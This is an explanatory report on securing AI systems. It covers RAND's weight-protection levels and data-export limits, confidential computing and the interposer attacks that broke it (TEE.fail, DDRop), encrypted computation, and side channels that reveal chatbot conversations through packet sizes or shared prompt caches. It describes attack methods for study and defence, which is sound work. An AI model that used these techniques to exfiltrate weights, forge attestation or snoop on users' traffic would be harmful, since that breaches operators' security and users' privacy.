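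The experts mostly agreed on the measures for levels one and two but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought level three was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The measures for the higher levels are therefore informed proposals, with little evidence yet of how well they work.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

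Every extra copy of the weights gives attackers another target. Attackers once took Uber's user data from database backups in a less secure part of its systems. RAND's security level two allows researchers to copy weights to other servers if those servers meet the same rules. At level three, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and making another copy requires special approval.

Level three also prevents authorised staff from reading the file directly. They work through an interface, a program that accepts only certain requests. The public service, for example, accepts text and returns tokens. Researchers training the model further could send it numerical inputs, receive the results of its final layer, and send back gradients, numbers that show how a change in each result would affect the error.

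Even a simple interface can leak the whole model. If a function returns one weight, given its position in the file, a program could call it a trillion times to copy the weights. RAND therefore recommends that security staff review each function for ways to extract the weights. This would make researchers' work harder, because much of the software they use to debug models or study their internal workings needs full access to the weights.

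For work that doesn't fit a narrow interface, RAND suggests letting researchers either run any code they like on a machine that strictly limits how much data comes out, or work in a room with an isolated computer and no storage devices. It suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the first method, 50 to use the second, and 20 to copy the weights.

### Approval by several people

A company sometimes needs another full copy of the model weights, for example when it opens a data centre. At level three, several people must approve each request for a copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and they fix the number of copies in advance. At least two people must approve any change to the code that protects the weights.

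An intruder who controls two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other. At level four, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours between the two steps, so that other staff have time to notice and block the change.

These rules fail if the software lets people get around them. Many systems let engineers override the approval step in an emergency, and some companies give administrators or legal staff access to all the keys. RAND considers such emergency access especially dangerous because it bypasses several defences at once. Its level five doesn't allow this access, so a company that loses a key can't recover the data encrypted with it.

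### Limits on outgoing data

A company can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how much data can leave the protected machines. Without a limit, the 2-terabyte example file would take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. At level four, RAND proposes enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with low-capacity cables, and suggests a maximum of about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, copying the whole file would take 20 years.

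But a thief may not need the full file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a model can still perform well with 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the file in the example to 500 gigabytes. Part of the model might also be useful. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. In the example, that is 200 gigabytes, which a thief could take in two years under an annual limit of 5 per cent of the full size. The company would have to lower the limit to 10 gigabytes a year, or 5 per cent of the useful size, to restore the 20-year delay.

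The number of people with a quota matters as much as the size of each quota. RAND gives the example of a 1-gigabyte monthly quota for each approved researcher, with a maximum of 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to remove the 500-gigabyte version, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months. Such a system therefore also needs a cap on total transfers that is lower than the sum of the individual quotas.

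A public chatbot has to send out far more data than a research machine. A limit of 5 per cent of 2 terabytes per year allows about 3,200 bytes a second, or about 800 tokens at four bytes each. A data centre answering thousands of people at once would exceed that. The operator could divide the service among many protected machines, each with its own limit, but an intruder who got into several of them could take a different part of the weights from each.

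RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether these limits are extremely useful and compatible with normal work, or ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, they seem to suit storage and research machines better than a busy service open to the public. They also don't stop customers from using a model's answers to imitate it.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders must judge a company mainly by what it publishes, because RAND did not design its levels as a certification scheme. For instance, OpenAI has described managed keys, which belong to level two, as well as temporary access and approval by more than one person, which belong to level three.

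Those measures alone do not put OpenAI at level three, which also requires restricted interfaces for every copy of the weights, an insider-threat programme, and tests by a well-funded outside team with employee credentials and access to the code. A company with excellent encryption but one poorly protected copy of the weights would not qualify, because strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

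In 2024, RAND's experts generally believed that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially those at the lower levels. Their belief does not establish that any particular developer has completed a level.

### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

Someone who knows how a leading model works may be able to build a similar one without stealing any weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the weight-security framework to this kind of knowledge, which they call algorithmic insights. They write that an insight "generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact". A company can put weights on a few guarded servers, but the same insight may appear in code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it.

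Limits on outgoing data offer almost no protection here. A connection that would take 20 years to carry the example model could carry a page of text in about a second. Narrow interfaces don't help much either, because researchers need to read and discuss an idea to improve it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for insights. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest attackers could easily exploit people and poor working practices. For example, an employee might accidentally reveal an insight in a conference talk.

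Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also propose five security levels for insights. Each level builds on suitable protection for the weights, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary good practice, which they think most leading developers might already follow. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme to detect insider threats. The top two could require shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

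A company could reasonably choose level four for its weights and only level two for its insights, perhaps because it considers the weights a more likely target or because stricter protection for insights would disrupt more of its daily work.

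## Can weights and prompts stay encrypted while the model runs?

Weights and prompts can stay encrypted on the disk, on the network and even in a server's main memory, but a processor has to decrypt them to compute at a useful speed. Confidential computing confines the decrypted data to hardware that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It slows a well-configured chatbot by a few per cent, and researchers have broken it several times with cheap equipment. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute without decrypting anything, but it can take thousands of times as long.

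### Why AES ciphertext is useless for arithmetic

A language model mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results. To do this on encrypted data, a server would need a cipher in which adding two ciphertexts gives the encryption of the sum. AES doesn't have this property, and a cipher that did would give attackers a pattern to exploit.

An example with four-bit numbers shows the problem. Suppose the AES output that GCM XORs with the data is 1010 for the first number and 0110 for the second. The number 3, or 0011 in binary, becomes 1001, which is 9. The number 5, or 0101, becomes 0011, which is 3. A server that adds the two ciphertexts gets 12, or 1100. Decrypting that sum by XORing it with the first AES output gives 6, with the second 10, and with both 0, but the right answer is 8. The sum would also fail GCM's authentication check because the data has been altered.

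### How a confidential session works

Cloud companies divide each physical server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel calls its version TDX and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Nvidia's recent GPUs can join such a machine, which makes the method practical for large models. A session goes roughly like this:

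1. The confidential virtual machine starts. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads, known as the launch measurement.
2. The processor signs a report that contains this measurement, using a key whose certificate leads back to the chipmaker. The GPU produces a signed report of its own. These reports are the attestation.
3. The owner of the weights checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the software it approved. If they match, its key management system releases the data key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in its protected memory.
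4. The user's app can make the same checks before it sends a prompt. Its encrypted connection then ends inside the virtual machine, so the provider's other servers see only ciphertext.
5. The weights and the prompt cross from the processor to the GPU under AES-GCM. The driver puts the encrypted data in ordinary shared memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it.
6. The GPU computes on readable numbers inside the protected boundary, and the answer returns by the same route.

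The strength of the boundary depends on the GPU generation. Chrapek and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, doesn't encrypt its own memory or protect the fast links between GPUs. If a model is too big for one H100, traffic between the GPUs therefore has to go through the main processor instead of directly over those links. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt both the memory and the links.

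### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the most detailed test of Blackwell hardware, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job with and without confidential computing on the same machine and disks to isolate its effect on speed. Confidential computing reduced the throughput of a model with 229 billion parameters by about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight.

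The loss was far greater with unadapted software, at 34 to 39 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. The software normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish, and the share of time it spent working fell from 74 to 57 per cent. With patches that moved the copying into the background, the loss on a single GPU was usually around 1 per cent, though this was measured with a different model.

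Commands are another source of delay. Each one that the processor sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One popular program sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which should add

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to each step. The measured time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28. Software can avoid most of this by recording a whole step in advance and sending it as one command. In a synthetic test, that change cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

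The GPU's arithmetic was hardly any slower. Most of the remaining slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which is heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so short replies were slowed most. The eight-GPU service ran 14 per cent slower when replies were 256 tokens long, but only about 1 per cent slower at 2,048 tokens. Training moves much more data between GPUs, and ran 10 to 13 per cent slower on eight of them. One training run with 8-bit numbers took 24 per cent longer.

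Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. Their study is more credible because they report unflattering results and explain the causes in detail. They did not test whether the protection works, and they left out attestation time.

Independent work on the older H100 gives a wider range. Chrapek and colleagues, who received hardware from Intel, rented one H100 in Microsoft's cloud and measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Mozilla's Anonym, found larger losses in Google's cloud. They report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent relative to the slower, confidential speed. Relative to the normal speed, which Asad and Grunseid use, the gaps are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent.

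| Study | Hardware | Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200 GPUs | Inference, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% or 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 GPU | Inference, 8 billion parameters, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | Training, about 40 billion parameters | 10–13% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU | Inference, 7 billion parameters | 4–8% |
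| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU | Inference, 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor, no GPU | Inference, 7 billion parameters | Under 10% |

Unpatched software could explain the Mozilla team's higher figures, but the team did not trace the cause of the extra time. It also left off Secure Boot, which checks a machine's software as it starts, so a fully secured system might perform differently. The team suggests reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity at first and then testing with real traffic. This is sensible for anyone who hasn't checked the software for the problems Asad and Grunseid found.

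None of these studies measured a model that needs several servers. Eight B200s, each with about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, hold about 1.46 terabytes, so the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would not fit unless its owner stored the weights in fewer bits. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through the main processor. On H100 systems, according to Chrapek and colleagues, this limits transfers to about 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 normally. The largest models could therefore lose much more than 3 per cent of their speed.

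For small jobs, a GPU may not be worth the money. Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential Intel processor when it handled few requests at a time. The processor's advantage disappeared as the requests became longer or more numerous. They also ran a document search system, including its database, entirely inside TDX and found it only 6 to 7 per cent slower.

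### Protecting a model on someone else's phone

When a developer puts a model on a phone, the phone's owner could steal it. Many developers leave such models unencrypted. Others encrypt the file, but someone who takes control of the operating system can copy the decrypted weights from memory.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) decrypts the weights only inside TrustZone, an isolated part of the Arm processors found in most phones. A simple version would add 11.6 seconds before an 8-billion-parameter model produces its first token, because the phone has to free 8 gigabytes of memory and then load and decrypt the file. Decryption takes only 0.9 seconds of that. Since the model always uses its weights in the same order, the system can start computing with the first ones while it is still decrypting the rest. The wait for the first token was 5 to 28 per cent longer than with an equally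 optimised but unprotected version, and later tokens came 1 to 5 per cent more slowly.

The design does not cover an owner who attaches probes to the memory chips, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory.

### Private AI services from Apple, Google and Meta

Three large companies have built consumer services on similar principles. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, which uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, which runs its Gemini models on its own AI chips. Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, which Meta cannot otherwise read.

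Attestation is useful to the public only if people know what the approved software does. Apple therefore publishes the software its servers run and lists each version in a public log. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software is in that log. Apple could still publish a flawed version, but it could not secretly send one user's requests to a special version without breaking the system's rules. Researchers can download the software and look for ways it might leak data. Google offered less to examine at launch, mainly a technical description and a review it commissioned from the security company NCC Group.

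Outsiders can't inspect the chips in the same way, or see who enters the data centre. They may not be able to tell which server they have reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encrypted connection. The researchers examined seven ways of combining the two, and none prevented an attack in which the client checks a report from a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing, among other systems.

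An attestation report identifies the software and confirms that the chip is genuine, but it doesn't show where the chip is. Location matters because some attackers can break a genuine chip's protection when they have it in their own workshop.

### Physical attacks on the memory

In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, said its device cost less than 50 euros. TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the type in current servers.

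None of these attacks breaks AES. TEE.fail exploits how server processors use it. When such a processor writes the same data to the same place in memory twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times. An observer can recognise these repeats and gradually match them to known values, without decrypting the ciphertext directly. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, watched a processor in this way while it signed data and worked out the secret signing key. Their second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000.

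That key let them sign attestation reports for machines with no protection. They ran AI software on an unprotected machine and passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. A customer who followed every step of the session above would have released the keys to the attacker.

An older Intel design for personal computers avoided the repeated ciphertexts but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Server processors can protect up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues argue that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to make this possible. Intel told them that an update to existing chips can't fix the repetition.

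The chipmakers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix, for the same reason. Their position is consistent, because they designed the technology for data centres whose operators control physical access to the servers. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they won't have to trust the operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the TEE.fail attack also requires control of the server's operating system. That requirement offers little protection when the suspected attacker is the operator.

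### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that an interposer built from $159 of parts can also change what a confidential machine does. The device makes the memory discard selected writes without alerting the processor, so the next read returns the old data. That data still decrypts correctly because it was encrypted correctly. Server processors can't detect that it is out of date because they don't keep the records needed to check.

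On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to read another customer's confidential virtual machine and then remove the traces. They also gave their own machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, so that a backdoored version would pass attestation. TDX's optional stronger mode stops the attack on other customers' machines but not the forged measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to alter data on a fully updated TDX system, and says earlier attacks could only read data.

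DDRop also undermines an assumption in the speed tests. Asad and Grunseid list detection of replayed memory among the guarantees whose overhead they measure, but the TDX hardware they used does not check whether data is current. The overhead is low partly because the chipmakers left out this check, which would have added substantially to it.

An attacker needs only one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the installer could be a technician, someone who handles the server during delivery, or a government with legal power over the data centre. A developer that runs its own guarded data centre is at less risk from this attack than a customer of an unfamiliar cloud company.

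Some attacks need no physical access, so the chipmakers can't dismiss them on the same grounds. *Mior* (2026) describes a way for a malicious hypervisor to stop an AMD processor from setting up the table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. The hypervisor can then read or change a confidential machine's memory, or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data that confidential machines leave in an AMD processor's cache, the small, fast memory inside the chip. AMD has given that flaw an official vulnerability number.

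Another study, *TDXRay*, tracks which parts of memory an Intel confidential machine uses, without reading the contents. AMD says in its own document, also titled *TDXRay*, that it has never claimed its design hides such patterns. It advises programmers to write code whose timing and memory use do not depend on secret data.

The signatures on attestation reports are another weak point. Intel's reports use P-256, one of the 256-bit elliptic curves that Valsorda believes AI companies have found a way to weaken. If that is right, a well-funded attacker might eventually forge reports without touching a server.

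These results weaken the case for treating confidential computing as a guarantee against the machine's operator, but it still adds a barrier. Without it, a dishonest administrator could copy the weights from memory using ordinary software. An administrator who has to install a custom circuit board or find an unpatched flaw in the processor has a harder task and is more likely to be caught. RAND's limits on outgoing data would still slow a thief who got past the encryption.

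### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip. It uses ciphertexts with a deliberate structure, so that adding or multiplying them does the same to the numbers inside. In a simplified version of an early scheme, the user picks a secret number p and encrypts a digit m as

c = m + 10r + pq

where r and q are random whole numbers and r is small. To decrypt c, the user divides it by p, takes the remainder and keeps its last digit.

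Suppose p is 1,009. With r = 2 and q = 5, the digit 3 becomes 5,068. With r = 4 and q = 7, the digit 2 becomes 7,105. A server that doesn't know p can still compute with these:

- The sum is 12,173. Dividing by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 65, and its last digit is 5, which is 3 + 2.
- The product is 36,008,140. The remainder is 966, and its last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2.

The method works because adding or multiplying the two ciphertexts also adds or multiplies their remainders, 23 and 42. The random part of each remainder, known as noise, hides the digit from the server. Noise grows slowly with addition but quickly with multiplication. If the server multiplies the product by 5,068 again, the remainder should be 966 × 23 = 22,218. That is larger than p, so dividing by p leaves only 20, and the user reads 0 instead of the correct last digit, 8.

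Practical schemes use much larger numbers and usually rely on lattice problems related to those behind ML-KEM. Noise builds up in these schemes too. Before it grows too large, the server can run bootstrapping, which performs the decryption steps on the ciphertext while everything stays encrypted. This produces a new ciphertext of the same number with less noise. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation, so programmers try to avoid long chains of multiplications.

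### Why softmax is expensive

Language models make that hard, because they don't only add and multiply. At every layer, a typical model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. It then turns the scores x₁, x₂ and so on into positive shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

An ordinary processor computes the exponentials and the division almost instantly. A server working on ciphertexts has to approximate both with additions and multiplications. One approximation of the exponential is

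e^x ≈ (1 + x/64)^64

which takes six multiplications in a row, because each squaring doubles the power. For x = 1 it gives 2.697 instead of 2.718. Division needs its own series of multiplications, in which each round improves on the previous guess. A model repeats all of this for many pairs of tokens in dozens of layers, with bootstrapping in between.

In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues concluded that homomorphic encryption was not practical for language models. They put its overhead at up to 10,000 times, in both computing time and data size. Even simple image-recognition models could take minutes to run. At that upper limit, a reply that usually takes ten seconds would take about 28 hours. Confidential computing, at a 3 per cent performance loss, would add about a third of a second.

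With homomorphic encryption, the user usually encrypts the prompt while the provider leaves its weights unencrypted, because multiplying a ciphertext by an ordinary number takes much less computation than multiplying two ciphertexts. The weights are then as exposed to an intruder as they were before. The encryption also doesn't show that the provider ran the promised model rather than a cheaper one, which attestation is meant to prove.

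### Splitting the numbers between servers

Secure multi-party computation hides data by splitting it among several servers. In the simplest form, two servers each receive a share that looks random, and the shares add up to the secret number. If all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, a user could split 3 into 58 and 45, which add up to 103, and 5 into 91 and 14, which add up to 105.

To add 3 and 5, each server adds the shares it holds and keeps the last two digits. One gets 58 + 91 = 149 and keeps 49, and the other gets 45 + 14 = 59. The user adds 49 and 59 to get 108, and the last two digits give the answer, 8. Neither server learns anything about the original numbers.

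Multiplying two secret numbers x and y takes more work, because the result depends on products of shares that different servers hold. A common solution uses two random numbers a and b and their product, which the servers receive in advance, also split into shares. They reveal the differences d = x − a and e = y − b to each other. These say nothing about x and y, since a and b are random and the servers use them only once. The servers can then compute shares of the answer from

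xy = ab + d·b + e·a + d·e

Every such multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, though they can send many at once. Functions like softmax take many rounds of messages, so the network often limits the speed more than the processors do.

In 2023 researchers used a multi-party computation system called PUMA to run LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three servers. It took about five minutes per token, so a 300-token reply would take 25 hours. Chrapek and colleagues consider multi-party computation about as impractical for language models as homomorphic encryption.

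### Who has to be trusted

| Approach | Who can't read the prompt | Who can't read the weights | Whom or what the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | Eavesdroppers on the network | Customers and eavesdroppers | The provider and its cloud company |
| Confidential computing | The machine's operator | The machine's operator | The chipmaker, the approved software, and everyone with physical access |
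| Homomorphic encryption | The provider | Customers | The provider to run the right model |
| Multi-party computation | Any one server's operator | Any one server's operator, if the weights are also split | The operators not to combine their shares |

With multi-party computation, who runs the servers matters more than how many there are. Three servers run by one company give little protection against that company, and a court with authority over all the operators could order them to reconstruct the data. Simple versions also rely on every server following the procedure, and guarding against one that cheats makes the system even slower.

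Confidential computing is the only one of the three alternatives fast enough for a commercial chatbot, so the physical attacks matter to anyone who wants to hide a prompt from the provider. Chuang and colleagues report that several affected services have begun checking chips' locations or accepting only particular chips in buildings they consider secure. Customers who rely on those checks are again trusting the people who run the data centre.

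## What does encrypted chatbot traffic still reveal?

Encryption hides the words of a chatbot conversation but not the size and timing of the messages that carry them. Researchers have used size and timing alone to work out what conversations were about and sometimes to reconstruct part of an answer. Customers of the same service can also learn something about each other, because a model responds faster to text that someone else has recently sent. None of these methods breaks AES. The provider can read the conversation without them because it decrypts the traffic itself.

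### How message sizes give away word lengths

With AES-GCM, the ciphertext is exactly as long as the data, and the authentication tag and other overhead add the same number of bytes each time. This reveals little about a file sent in one piece. Chatbots, however, stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user can start reading. If every token travels in its own message without padding, then

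size of encrypted message = length of token + constant

Suppose the answer is "See a doctor today". In the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, the constant was 102 bytes, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho*. A token usually includes the space before the word, so an eavesdropper would see these four messages:

| Token | Length, including any space | Size of encrypted message |
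|---|---|---|
| See | 3 | 105 |
| a | 2 | 104 |
| doctor | 7 | 109 |
| today | 6 | 108 |

The eavesdropper can find the constant by using the same chatbot and comparing its answers with the traffic they produce. Subtracting it leaves token lengths of 3, 2, 7 and 6. "Ask a lawyer first" and "Buy a bigger house" both fit this pattern, so the lengths alone don't identify the answer. A longer answer gives more clues, such as tokens of length 1, which are almost always punctuation because even the word "a" normally comes with a space.

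### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

In early 2024 ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and most other assistants sent their tokens without padding. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into English. They trained it on answers from GPT-4, from which it learned the stock phrases that assistants use, especially at the start of a reply.

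They tested it on 10,000 new answers. It recovered the topic of the opening segment, roughly a sentence, in 55 per cent of cases, and almost the exact wording in 29 per cent. For whole answers, it recovered the topic in 38 per cent of cases and every character in only about 0.3 per cent. The test for a correct topic was loose. In one case, it counted the model's sentence about sleep patterns as a match for an original about alcohol's effect on liver function.

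The success rate for the opening segment was 36 to 38 per cent on traffic captured from ChatGPT's website. OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software, sent tokens in pairs, and the success rate there was 18 per cent.

### Recognising a topic

An eavesdropper may only want to know who is discussing a particular subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this, using 28 commercial models. They prepared 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, put each version to every model 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart by the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and tested them on versions of the money-laundering question that the classifiers had not seen.

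For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier could find a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for these models, every conversation the classifier flagged would still be about money laundering on a network where only one conversation in 10,000 is.

That projection depends on a false-alarm rate very close to zero, and the test was too small to establish one. The published figures imply that each test included about 2,340 ordinary conversations. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 780, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, among a million ordinary conversations and 100 about money laundering, the classifier would flag 20 correctly and about 1,280 wrongly. The Quora questions also covered a wide range of subjects, so few would have resembled the target. A question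 about tax evasion might be harder to distinguish from one about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

Watching the same person for longer makes the attack more practical. Suppose the eavesdropper suspects someone only if at least two of their ten conversations are flagged, and suppose errors are independent. At the rates above, someone who asks about money laundering in every conversation has a 62 per cent chance of being suspected, while someone who never does has a chance of about 1 in 13,500.

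### Leaks from faster text generation

Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model or a lookup table guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The server sends correct guesses together, so predictable phrases produce larger messages than unusual ones. The pattern of large and small messages therefore depends on the answer, even if the provider hides the length of individual tokens.

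In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) sent 50 medical questions to a model on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles away. They recorded the encrypted traffic for each question 30 times to train a classifier. From message sizes, the classifier then identified which question a new request contained with 77.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. Accuracy using timing alone was 14.4 per cent, because network delays blurred the pattern.

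Accuracy fell to 24 per cent when the model could vary its wording more. In tests of three other forms of speculative decoding, accuracy peaked at 19 to 40 per cent when users phrased the questions differently from the training examples. The attack therefore works better against a service that answers a small set of standard questions than against a general chatbot.

### What the 2026 research adds

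*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the largest follow-up, covers 60,000 conversations with ten models. From the encrypted replies alone, a classifier could tell which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as writing code or summarising a text, 67 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. It identified the model about 96 per cent of the time, even when the researchers withheld all the packet-size measurements. The grouping of packets into bursts carried much of the same information, so a provider that hides only one feature, such as packet size, may get little protection.

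They also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task from a single agent's traffic with 67 to 78 per cent accuracy, depending on how the team was organised. These conditions favoured an attacker because the researchers ran the models on their own server without a commercial provider's defences, and the classifier only had to choose from a known list.

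### Padding, grouping and dummy messages

Providers can make the sizes less informative in several ways, and McDonald and Bar Or tested three of them on models that were hard to protect. They scored how well a classifier found target conversations without false alarms, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Defence | Cost | Leakage that remained | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | Up to 8 times as much data, not counting overhead, in Wei and colleagues' strongest version | Score fell from 97.5 to 92.9 | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft |
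| Padding every message to the same size | 230 times as much data, not counting overhead | Sizes revealed nothing, but timing was still visible | None reported |
| Sending five tokens at a time | Text appears in jumps | Score fell from 98.2 to 94.8 on the most resistant model, and much further on most others | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba group tokens, in varying numbers |
| Adding dummy messages | 2 to 3 times as much traffic | Score fell from 98.1 to 93.3 | None reported |

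The 230-fold increase is small in absolute terms because tokens are tiny. With 102 bytes of overhead per message, total traffic would grow about 11 times, and a 300-token answer would take about 340 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Sending the whole answer at once would hide the individual tokens without any padding, but users would have to wait for it. The total time would still reveal roughly how many tokens the answer contains. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes this leak as much harder to remove because it comes from the way models generate text.

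OpenAI and xAI fixed the Whisper Leak problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. McDonald and Bar Or judged that, given the attacks known at the time, the remaining leakage probably posed no practical risk.

A provider's defences don't always protect the user. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found that only the big vendors' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, were fully protected, because they group tokens and pad messages. An independent app may receive padded data from the provider but remove the padding and stream the tokens to its users one by one. Using a chatbot built this way on GPT-4o, the researchers sorted medical conversations into ten topics with 92 per cent accuracy.

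### Who can watch

The eavesdropper has to see the traffic between the user and the service. An internet provider, a government with access to its network, an employer or the operator of a café's wi-fi can do this without access to the user's device or the service's servers. The eavesdropper also needs sample traffic from the same chatbot, which anyone can collect by using it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists these requirements as drawbacks even for companies monitoring their own networks, and adds that the result is only a probability. An error matters little to an advertiser, but it could be serious for someone a government suspects of dissent.

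Post-quantum key exchange would stop an eavesdropper from decrypting recorded traffic later, but it leaves the sizes and times as they are.

### What one customer can learn about another

Before a model answers, it computes intermediate numbers from the prompt. Providers often store, or cache, these numbers for reuse. If a later prompt starts with exactly the same text, the server skips that part of the computation and the reply starts sooner. An attacker with an ordinary account can send a guess and measure how soon the reply starts. A fast start suggests that somebody has recently sent the same text. If the attacker already knows how a confidential document begins, they can try different continuations and extend the text piece by piece.

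Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. OpenAI now separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account.

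This separation can fail when customers go through a relay, a company that offers many providers' models through one account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept customers' caches apart when customers used them directly. But the relay OpenRouter logged in to each provider with its own shared credentials, so one customer's requests could hit another's cached text. This happened in every test at Groq and in 4.8 per cent of tests at OpenAI. The problem disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

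Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, later found such sharing on 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings they tested. Many providers report how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker doesn't need to measure response times. On one commercial route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive pieces of a text they had planted. The text held 16 bits of information, equivalent to choosing among four options for each piece.

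Real secrets are harder to guess. Some software shares the cache only in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker has to guess a whole block correctly. If each token has ten plausible choices, there are 10^16 possible combinations. Guessing one missing name in a standard letter could take far fewer attempts.

### Separate caches or random delays

The most reliable defence is a separate cache for each customer. Software can do this by adding a secret value, called a salt, to the label under which it stores cached text, so that identical prompts from different customers no longer match. The overhead depends on how much cached text the customers would otherwise have shared. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that full separation made the typical wait for the first token about 45 per cent longer on a 14-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues estimated that costs would rise by 1.7 to 2.5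 per cent if customers still shared cached public instructions at the start of a prompt and had separate caches only for the private text that follows.

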